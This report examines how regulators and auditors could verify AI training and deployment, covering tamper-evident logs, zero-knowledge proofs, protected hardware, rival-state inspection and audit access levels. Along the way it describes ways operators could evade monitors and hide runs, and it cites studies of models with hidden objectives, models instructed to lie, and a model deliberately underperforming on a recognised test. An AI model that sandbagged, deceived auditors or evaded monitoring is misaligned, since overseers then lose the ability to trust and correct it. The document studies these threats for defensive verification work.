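In 2026 ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* covered 84 active logs and 30.1 billion certificates. Most of the world's certificates go into logs run by five organisations, according to the security publisher Feisty Duck. In September 2026 Cloudflare announced its own certificate authority in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates*. The proposed Merkle Tree Certificate format brings web certificates closer to the kind of witnessed log that Valsorda describes.

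### Entries that were false from the start

A Merkle tree can reveal later changes to a log entry, but it can't show whether the entry was true when it was written. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their recorder captures everything, and they warn that once an intruder controls a computer, nobody can trust the entries it writes afterwards. A data-centre operator controls its computers from the start, so this warning applies to every entry they write.

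One defence is to keep records of the work outside the machine that does it. The software that assigns jobs to chips, the power meter and a device on the network can each keep a separate log, with its own signing key. An operator that wants to hide a run then has to make all three logs consistent with each other.

Sequence numbers help reveal missing entries. If a sealed meter numbers every reading before signing it, a jump from 4,017 to 4,019 shows that someone has removed one. The meter should also report at fixed times, even when nothing is happening, because otherwise an operator could unplug it and claim there was nothing to record. But work that bypasses the meter gets no number. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using remote attestation to show that an agent's commands pass through an unmodified recorder, which would make bypassing it harder but not impossible.

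The regulator can look for such work by comparing the log with physical measurements. Suppose the log lists 1,000 chips as idle from midnight to six, and each chip draws 100 watts when idle and 700 when busy. The chips should use 600 kilowatt-hours. If the electricity company's records show 4,200, the log is false. Smaller lies are harder to catch. If all 1,000 chips are busy but the log lists 50 of them as idle, the site draws only about 4 per cent more power than the log implies, and ordinary variation in cooling might hide the difference. The regulator could also check network traffic, since chips that train a large model together exchange a lot of data.

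These comparisons work better for a whole site than for one request to an AI model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern models in use and rates power monitoring of individual requests as speculative because none of the major providers examined offers it.

### What a public log gives away

Certificate logs publish the name of every site that has a certificate, including sites that a company never meant outsiders to find. The ctlogs.dev service can search 6.8 billion of these names, some of which disappeared from the internet long ago. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a post on a certificate reseller's blog, warned customers that logging would permanently expose internal addresses and the names of unreleased products.

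Checking a log can also leak information, because a browser that asks a log about one certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. In *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017) designed a way for browsers to audit logs without this leak, and a way to log private addresses without revealing them.

A data centre's log could contain customers' prompts and the schedule of an unannounced model. It could also reveal what the monitor missed. If an operator hid a run on 3 May and the published log has no flag for that day, the operator knows that the trick worked.

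A log can limit this by publishing only hashes and keeping the entries private. Plain hashes don't protect anything that people can guess, such as the email addresses on Valsorda's key server. A commitment solves this by adding a random number, but Valsorda needed the same address to produce the same result each time so that its owner could find every entry about it. So the server uses a verifiable random function, which is like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check.

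Even a log of hashes reveals how many entries there are and when they arrive, which may be enough to work out a training schedule. Adding entries at fixed intervals would hide most of that pattern and also make a disconnected meter noticeable. Deletion is also difficult, because removing a person's entry would break the tree. The operator can instead encrypt the underlying data and later destroy the key. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether that satisfies European data protection law depends on the circumstances.

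The operator could instead publish totals, such as the computation used each month and the number of flags. Totals reveal much less, but outsiders can't check them against a list of hashes. They need either an auditor to add up the private entries or a cryptographic proof that the sum is right.

The third option is for the operator to publish each root immediately but hold back the entries for a year, until the models are on sale and the schedule no longer matters. Because the root is already public, the operator can't change the entries in the meantime without being detected. The delay protects trade secrets well, but a violator can still exploit the monitor's blind spots a year later unless the regulator has fixed them. The regulator should therefore wait longest before releasing the detailed record of flags.

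### Logs for AI agents and model inference

The major AI providers already keep extensive records, but outsiders can't verify them. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated May 2026. All four meter every request. Some also authenticate the record of an agent's actions, but none lets a third party check it independently. Three log which sources a model cited, but don't protect those logs against later editing.

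The logs that companies have opened to public checking mostly cover software. Apple's log, for example, lists the programs that its private AI servers may run. Research prototypes also record what an AI agent does. *Right to History* (2026) proposes a Merkle log of agents' actions at the operating-system level. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of ensuring that a decision to allow or block an AI action is safely stored and can be recovered. Its design keeps evidence locally rather than in a public log.

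*Agent Flight Recorder* is the most fully tested of these. For each action, it stores what the agent proposed, which other agent, if any, requested it, which safety rules the system applied, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy. The entries form a chain, and the system builds a Merkle tree over every hundred of them. It then publishes a root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

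In the tests, this combination caught every edit, deletion and reordering. The researchers detected split views only when they compared the logs with the roots on the blockchain. Recording an action typically took about 48 millionths of a second, and each entry needed 512 bytes, compared with 272 for an ordinary log. Publishing the roots for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At those rates, a data centre writing one entry a second would pay about $720 a year on the cheaper network and use 16 gigabytes of storage a year.

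Almost all the tests used simulated agents, and the only real data came from five coding tasks with 38 actions. The researchers also didn't compare their system with a conventional transparency log, though they accept that one may be cheaper and simpler if the parties can agree on it beforehand. A national regulator can choose a log and require companies to use it. The blockchain is more attractive to rival states that don't trust each other's infrastructure.

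An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive keys that decrypt only those three. This protects the rest as long as the operator chooses which keys to hand over, but a court that seized the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also want recorders to put up a deposit that outsiders could claim by proving fraud, which would give people a financial reason to examine logs they might otherwise ignore. The deposit could reward someone who finds two signed versions of a log. It would do much less to uncover an action that was never logged, because the log would contain no evidence of it.

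## Can compliance be proved without revealing the model, data or code?

Outsiders can use a public log of hashes to check that nobody has altered a given day's entry, but not whether that day's work was lawful. To find that out, somebody has to inspect the work, or the operator has to prove something about it without revealing it.

Researchers have proposed three ways to prove compliance without revealing the model, data or code. The operator can rely on cryptography alone, run the check inside protected hardware, or let rival parties process the evidence on equipment that each of them controls or has inspected.

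| | Zero-knowledge proof | Protected hardware | Equipment rivals run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes public | A hash of the model, the claim and the proof | Hashes of the model and the test, and the score | Possibly only a verdict |
| What stays secret | The model's weights, and the data if the prover wishes | The weights and the test questions | Everything except hashes and the verdict |
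| Whom one must trust | The people who wrote the proof software and ran its setup | The chip's maker and anyone with physical access | One's own machines, plus guards and inspectors |
| Cost | Roughly 100,000 times the original computation for tiny models | 2.2 times the same processor without protection; 48 times a graphics chip | A target of under 10 per cent of the monitored hardware; nobody has built it |

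### A credit score from an approved model

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank wants to do this without handing over the model, which is a trade secret.

To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the model multiplies two figures about each applicant by secret weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and adds the results. The weights are 3 and 2, so an applicant with the figures 4 and 5 scores 22. A zero-knowledge proof would work as follows:

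1. When the regulator approves the model, the bank publishes a commitment, *c* = H(*r*, *w*₁, *w*₂), where *r* is a long random number.
2. The bank makes a statement: it knows numbers *r*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ for which H(*r*, *w*₁, *w*₂) = *c* and 4*w*₁ + 5*w*₂ = 22.
3. The bank's software produces a proof, a short file that it could not feasibly have made without knowing such numbers.
4. The auditor runs a public program that checks the file against *c*, the applicant's figures and the score. The program accepts or rejects it.

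Without the commitment the statement would be worthless, because many other weights also give 22, such as 8 and −2.

The file can be short because comparing two polynomials at one random point will almost always reveal whether they differ. A polynomial is an expression such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. The software breaks the calculation into additions and multiplications and encodes all the steps in polynomials, two of which are identical if every step is right and differ if any step is wrong. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and the checker compares them at one point drawn at random from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, the chance of missing an error is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰. In practice a hash usually determines the point, as in the Swiss voting proofs, so that anyone can check the file later.

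The proof reveals nothing about the weights, but the published scores might. If the bank also publishes that an applicant with the figures 1 and 1 scored 5, anyone can solve the two equations and find that the weights are 3 and 2. Real models have far too many weights for such simple algebra, but a zero-knowledge proof still doesn't hide anything that can be worked out from the published inputs and outputs.

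### What ZKMLOps costs and what it leaves open

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a software framework that organises such proofs into a repeatable audit. The bank's commitment covers the weights and everything else that defines the calculation, so changing any of these invalidates earlier proofs. A Merkle root fixes the list of approved test inputs, which prevents the bank from substituting easier ones.

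The smallest model tested had 110 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). Producing a score took about 5 millionths of a second, and proving it took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, and the proof was 33 kilobytes. The largest model, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, took 7.8 seconds to prove. A version with 0.4 million parameters took just as long, because the software padded both calculations to the same size. The test therefore doesn't show how quickly proving time rises for models whose calculations exceed that size.

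Other systems have handled larger models. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). Leading models can be dozens of times larger.

Proving only a random sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. If it set aside 100 chips for proofs, it could check about 11,000 requests. If every proof passed, an auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the company had misreported less than 0.028 per cent of its requests. Within that limit, the company could still misreport almost 5 million requests a day. This might be good enough for a rule against mass deployment of an unapproved model, but it would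 not be for a rule against helping anyone to design a pathogen.

The auditor has to trust the proof software instead of the bank's word. The two proof systems that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested also need a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from it could forge proofs. The Swiss voting system had a similar weakness, so the setup should take place in public view. Someone with a powerful quantum computer could also forge these proofs. Hash-based proof systems are believed to resist such attacks, but their proofs are longer.

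The bank could prove things about the approved model while using a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap, and compare it to Volkswagen's software, which behaved differently during emissions tests. They suggest closing the gap with remote attestation or a hash chain of every answer the bank gives. The auditor could also demand proofs for a random sample of the scores that real customers received. That would expose a substitute model if the bank used it often enough to appear in the sample.

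### Proving a training run

Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced a single answer, because training repeats an enormous calculation many thousands of times. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion to prove.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design that they think would add only 2 to 10 per cent overhead. It keeps the overhead low mainly by proving a sample of the calculation instead of all of it.

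Before training, the developer commits to a description of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. At every step of training it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and a device on the network hashes the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks a step. The developer re-runs that step and proves that randomly chosen values match the hashes and follow correctly from one another, without ever showing the auditor the model's design.

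If 1 per cent of the results are false, the chance that a sample of 4,605 values misses all the false ones is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. If only one value in 10,000 is false, that chance rises to about 63 per cent. The designers therefore also rely on the network record and on hashes that link each layer of the model to the next.

The system would first produce a genesis proof, showing that the machines can carry out the committed procedure, and then proofs of individual steps. The developer could also promise in advance to stay below a limit such as 10²⁶ operations. Each step proof would then include a running total, and the developer could not produce a valid proof once the total passed the limit.

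Rounding is a particular difficulty because it makes the result depend on the order of additions. If a chip rounded every result to a whole number, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 1,001. Real chips round much more finely, but the same problem occurs. Earlier proof systems avoided it by converting the model to exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the rounded calculation itself. This requires the developer to make the chips add in the same order every time, which slows them down.

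This accounts for most of the estimated overhead. The researchers measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. They applied those figures to a training run for a 405-billion-parameter model with a budget of $100 million. Proving one complete step of that run would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours and cost about $14,000. A mix of about 10,600 smaller and larger challenges would cost $326,000.

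Checking only the limit on computation would cost less, at $15,000 to $25,000, because the likely ways of cheating leave obvious traces. If a developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared, each random check has an even chance of landing on undeclared data, so seven checks expose the fraud more than 99 per cent of the time.

These numbers come from a design that nobody has run from end to end. Training depends on backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has yet proved this calculation in the chips' own arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters, and failure to do so would force a redesign. They list 13 open problems and think a usable prototype could take about 36 months. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, and mixture-of-experts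 models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many of the strongest models use at least one of these. Chips might also make 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and researchers can't yet reliably tell them from small acts of fraud.

Even a perfect system of this kind would cover only declared runs. Every proof starts from a commitment, and a developer that hides a run makes no commitment for the auditor to challenge. The network device would detect extra steps on the cluster where it was installed, but could not detect runs on other clusters.

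Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared work as a separate task with two parts, accounting for all the chips in known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden other data centres. Cryptography can help with the first part by making the declarations reliable enough to be totalled, but it can't locate hidden data centres.

### An audit that runs inside a chip

Protected hardware avoids most of the extra computation that mathematical proofs require, because the chip runs the ordinary calculation and then signs a statement about it. *Attestable Audits* describes three steps.

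The first is optional. If a model is too large for the protected area, the developer loads it into a trusted execution environment that compresses it and signs a statement linking the original and compressed versions. In the audit, the protected area decrypts the developer's model and the auditor's test, runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code can't interfere with the result, and publishes a single overall score. When a customer sends the model a question, another protected area checks that it has loaded the audited model, then returns the answer with a signed statement that names the model and its score.

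The system, designed by University of Cambridge researchers, has six goals. Users should be able to verify which model was tested, which test was used and which model produced their answer. The weights and test data should stay confidential, the testing environment should be open to inspection, and nothing should remain in memory from one user to the next.

A prototype on Amazon's cloud service ran Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to fit. The model received 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and harmful replies.

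| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General-knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of cores, no protection | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, no protection, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running the audit in Amazon's protected areas multiplied the price by 2.2, mainly because it required a larger machine. Using an ordinary processor raised the price more, but was necessary because the protected areas couldn't use a graphics chip. Altogether the audit cost about 48 times as much as running the model normally, and 100,000 tokens took about 15 hours. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times if they move the system to graphics chips with built-in protection. Large models would still be a problem because they need several chips.

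Compression also weakens the certificate. The score fell from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent, apparently mostly because of compression, so a developer that audits the compressed version and sells the original has tested a noticeably different model. The rate of harmful replies was almost the same, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent, but that doesn't show that compression would preserve a more dangerous ability equally well. The signed score also can't show whether a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

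Users of the prototype have to trust Amazon, which supplied the protected hardware and ran the data centre. Amazon has no stake in the model's score, but if the developer owned the servers, the physical attacks of 2025 would be a much greater concern. Running the audit on hardware from several companies would let each user choose which signature to believe, but it would put the secrets at greater risk, because breaking any one system could leak them all. The public must also trust the auditor's choice of test, because the questions are secret.

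### Six layers of evidence

Rival governments may not accept a chip maker's signature. Baker and colleagues therefore looked for checks that don't all depend on the same supplier. They found six that could apply to projects using thousands of AI chips for months: security features inside the chips, network taps that copy traffic between chips, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

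They argue that each layer, if complete, could verify compliance on its own. If three layers each missed 30 per cent of violations and failed independently, together they would miss less than 3 per cent. In practice the layers might fail together, for example if one company supplied parts for both the taps and the chips.

Some layers could be used sooner than others. States could start a whistleblower programme or interview staff without waiting for new technology, but nobody knows how well this would work against a small and loyal team. Features inside the chips would give the clearest view of what they are doing, but older or insecure chips might need replacing. Taps and sensors could go into existing data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research, a cheat could probably defeat both the chip features and these devices.

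They also warn that verification can concentrate power, because a device that can switch off a rival's chips could be used as a weapon as well as for monitoring. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### A design without shared chips

Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to build a general-purpose chip that two rival states would both trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing tiny amounts of chemicals in the silicon, without adding any parts, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

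In this design, each side instead relies on its own machines and checks the other's output:

1. The verifier's taps copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers. They send the verifier hashes of it, while the prover keeps the traffic itself.
2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The prover takes the matching data to a guarded room in its own data centre with no ordinary network connection.
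3. The room contains at least three sets of machines, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the work.
4. If they all agree, a very short verdict leaves the room and both sides receive it.

The prover will worry that a tap might leak secrets, so it receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes. This solves much of the problem Simmons found in signed sensor data, because a hash has only one correct value. A tap could still hide information in the timing or colour of its light signals, so the prover's equipment receives each signal and retransmits it. The verifier gets a copy of the new signal to check that the prover hasn't changed the message.

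The two sides need to inspect only simple parts together, such as one-way data links and glass splitters that divide a beam of light. A splitter contains no software, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

Re-running a large model requires powerful AI chips, which the other side might have sabotaged. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple device control them. The device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the answer that the prover claimed, so a sabotaged chip lacks the information it would need to fake a matching answer.

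If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the machines get a different result from the one the prover declared, the cause might be cheating or a technical fault, and the two governments need an agreed way to find out which. A machine could also cause a disagreement on purpose to leak secret information, because a pause in the verdicts can convey one bit. The governments would therefore have to agree on a limit to the number of such faults.

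The public could check very little of this. But if two hostile governments both accept a verdict, their agreement is some evidence that it is true, since each would like to catch the other breaking the rule. The evidence would be weaker if both had broken the rule and preferred to keep quiet.

### Would anyone install it?

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It should also be ready in weeks or months once they decide to use it. These are targets, and several components don't exist yet. Taps are easier to fit at the edge of a cluster than between its chips, where traffic is much heavier and delays slow down the work. Taps are therefore better suited to monitoring models in use than to monitoring training.

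The taps collect enough evidence to identify every piece of AI work, and the verifier could examine old records with new programs. That makes evasion harder, because a cheat can't know what future programs will detect. But it could also cause political trouble. If Coe and Vaynman's model is right, states refuse inspections because of what else inspectors may learn. A prover could demand the right to approve each new program, but a prover that cheated could then block any program that would expose it.

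IFP, an American think tank, prefers to build verification into AI chips. It wants each chip to have a second processor that checks how the chip is used, inside an enclosure that wipes secrets and disables the chip if someone tampers with it. It calls zero-knowledge proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI, though it supports further research on them. It doesn't expect industry to build the hardware unprompted, because no company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives, so it proposes a three-year public programme costing about $30 million.

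Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. This is compatible with IFP's timetable, since its programme would end with a prototype and leave production to industry. By the time these chips arrive, companies will have installed millions more without the feature. A treaty that had to start sooner would need equipment that fits existing data centres, even if it gave a less complete view.

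### Checking a list that must stay secret

None of these methods can show that a secret rule or test is fair. Apple faced this problem in 2021, when it proposed to check iCloud photos against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. It wanted to find matches without learning about anyone's other photos. It also had to keep the list secret from users so that offenders couldn't test their images against it and alter the ones that matched. Critics feared that a government could add political images to the list without outsiders knowing. Apple later withdrew the plan.

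The list contained perceptual hashes. Unlike the hashes in a log, these are designed to stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits an image, and two unrelated images can occasionally share one. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents cryptographic protocols that let the public check three things about such a system while the list stays secret.

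**Outside groups have approved the list.** The service could commit to its list, and child-protection groups in several countries could examine the entries and sign the commitment. A government that wanted to add a protest photograph would then have to deceive or pressure every group as well as the company. This protection depends on the groups being independent and checking the entries carefully.

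**A particular lawful image is not on the list.** A newspaper could ask for a proof about a famous photograph of a demonstration. The proof would rule out the abuse for that photograph, but not for one that nobody asked about. The service also has to restrict requests to lawful images, or offenders could use requests to learn what is on the list.

Users eventually learn of false matches, so a service can't wrongly flag someone's photos and hide it forever. But they are notified only after they have lost privacy, and the notice may not help against a corrupted list. If someone has secretly added a protest photograph to the list, a copy of it on a user's phone is technically a correct match.

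Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical and efficient, but accept that technology can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it.

An AI regulator could adapt all three ideas. Outside experts could approve its secret detection rules and sign a commitment to them, and the regulator could tell operators about false alarms once an inquiry was over. It would have to be more careful with proofs that a lawful workload won't raise a flag. If the secret margin is a whole number from 1 to 20 per cent, an operator could find it in five questions by halving the range each time. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting outside experts choose the example workloads and giving every operator the same proofs.

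## How much access does an independent auditor need?

Instead of publishing its detection rules, a regulator can ask outside experts to approve them. The experts see the confidential material, and the public sees only their conclusion. A one-page statement that the monitor worked would give a violator almost no help, but readers would have to trust that the auditor was honest and competent and that the operator showed the auditor enough to judge it.

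*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR also read an unredacted safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

### Why publication alone falls short

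Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. In the new paper, he and his colleagues go further and argue that the public can't do this checking alone. Many details about safety and security are legitimately secret, and others mean little to readers without expertise. Companies also choose what to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether they softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the riskiest models may never reach the public because developers use them only internally. A company's own audit department doesn't solve the problem. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

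An auditor with privileged access can still check one part of a company and draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and all four kinds they describe could occur in the data centre. The monitor might work perfectly on the newest cluster while an older cluster has no monitor. The operator might change the settings a week after the auditor approved them. The meters and the software might each pass inspection but together miss work that moves between clusters. Or the monitor might be sound while the company guards its model weights so badly that a thief could steal them and run the model elsewhere. The paper therefore recommends auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

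### Four levels of assurance

Auditors classify access by how much of a model they can inspect. With black-box access, they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights and all the model's intermediate calculations. Auditors may also need things outside the model, such as training data, logs and interviews with staff.

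Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Anything the company deliberately hides |
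| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | The company's own test results are repeatable, and it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed limit | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, or several parties conspiring |
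| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, verified hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to the agreed restrictions even if it was trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes the areas sampled are typical. At AAL-3 the auditor still assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to convince a rival state, so the auditor assumes that a company or government with ample resources will exploit any chance to deceive.

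In the data-centre example, an AAL-2 audit could show that the monitor handled declared runs correctly, but it couldn't rule out a hidden run. The regulator would need at least AAL-3 to do that.

That level doesn't exist yet. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders.

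For an auditor at the higher levels, the main obstacle is being confident that the company has left out nothing important. This is hard because very small acts can have large consequences. For example, an employee could quickly switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. The other two obstacles are the need to keep watching after the first inspection and the trade-off between transparency and security.

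Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, vetting auditors and splitting secrets among them. They also want research on cryptographic proofs and trustworthy hardware. These technical methods still need much more work, as the 2025 attacks on chip attestation showed.

### The argument over black-box access

Researchers already disagreed in 2024 about how much access to a model auditors need. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, recount that some researchers, including Cen, argued that year that black-box access was a necessary minimum. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that it was insufficient for rigorous audits.

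A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues supported Casper's side. Teams of auditors examined a language model with a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. The successful team had two advantages, so this comparison can't show whether it needed the weights, the training data or both.

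Companies resist giving this kind of access because it exposes trade secrets and personal data. If an auditor could get the same result by asking more questions or using more computing power, the two sides could negotiate how much access to give.

### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues tested how far such exchanges work. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that they trained to audit a model using only the information they gave it. They varied how many of the model's internal layers the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, using size to represent computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

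| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect when a language model is lying | Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

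**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which can range from 0 to 1. Using a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and among the larger probes, making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it without seeing inside. An auditor who compared yes-or-no answers from two equally sized groups would have a typical error of at most about 1/√*n* after *n* queries, which is 0.5 after 4 queries and 0.1 after 100.

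**Manipulation.** The second task simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor submitted an input, the developer returned the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input so that the response would reverse the answer but still look plausible. They scored the probe by how often it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

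With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the real input that later layers have lost. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

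The third task was to detect lies. The researchers used existing transcripts in which a language model judged whether a statement was true. In some, the model had been instructed to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not.

Access to a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers, but only about 0.06 when it did. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts.

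### What can replace what

These results show roughly how far data, queries and computing power can substitute for access. For lies, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, and one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. For fairness, queries and computing power could replace nearly all the access. For manipulation, nothing could make up for having only the lowest level of access, because a bare prediction contains no sign of which input produced it.

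The rate also depended on the model. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added only 0.08 for Gemma but 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more data could fully make up for a lack of access to the hidden layers. If a regulator based its access rules on Gemma, auditors of Mistral would get too little access.

A high score could also badly mislead an auditor. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one of these, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing. More transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and more access had the same effect for some kinds, perhaps because the probes had learned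 details peculiar to their training examples. Real auditors face the same difficulty, since they rarely have labelled examples of the deception they are looking for.

The experiments are more useful for deciding what regulators should ask than for setting numerical requirements in law. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, and the third used a benchmark. A cleverer probe might do better with the same resources. The researchers didn't test access to weights, training data, documents or staff, which companies most want to protect. The dishonest developer in the experiments passed on the genuine internal layers for the substituted input. A real developer might try to fake the layers too, although Goyal and colleagues point out that many consistent layers are harder to fake than one answer.

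The manipulation task is the closest to checking a monitor, because an operator that shows an auditor genuine readings from the wrong training run is doing much the same thing as the simulated developer. Repeated queries won't help the auditor detect this if the only answer it sees is "compliant". But an auditor who wants to know whether the monitor raises more false alarms against small companies than large ones may need only a long list of its decisions.

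### Leaks through the auditor

An auditor who sees a company's secrets can lose or sell them. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the most sensitive material on the company's premises, where some members of the audit team could read it on monitored computers under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members see confidential data but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds background checks, limits on what auditors take away, and physical separation from work unrelated to the audit.

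On-site access can compromise the audit, however. A company that supervises the auditors' computers may see which tests they run and prepare for those tests next time. Brundage and colleagues want a testing environment that hides the company's secrets from the outside world and the auditors' tests from the company. Protected hardware might provide one, but pilots so far have used only small, undeployed models.

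Computer security cannot stop auditors from remembering what they learn. An auditor who works for several developers can compare their safety practices and spread good ones, which is one of the main arguments for outside auditors. But each developer will worry that its rivals are learning from it through the auditor.

### Who chooses and pays?

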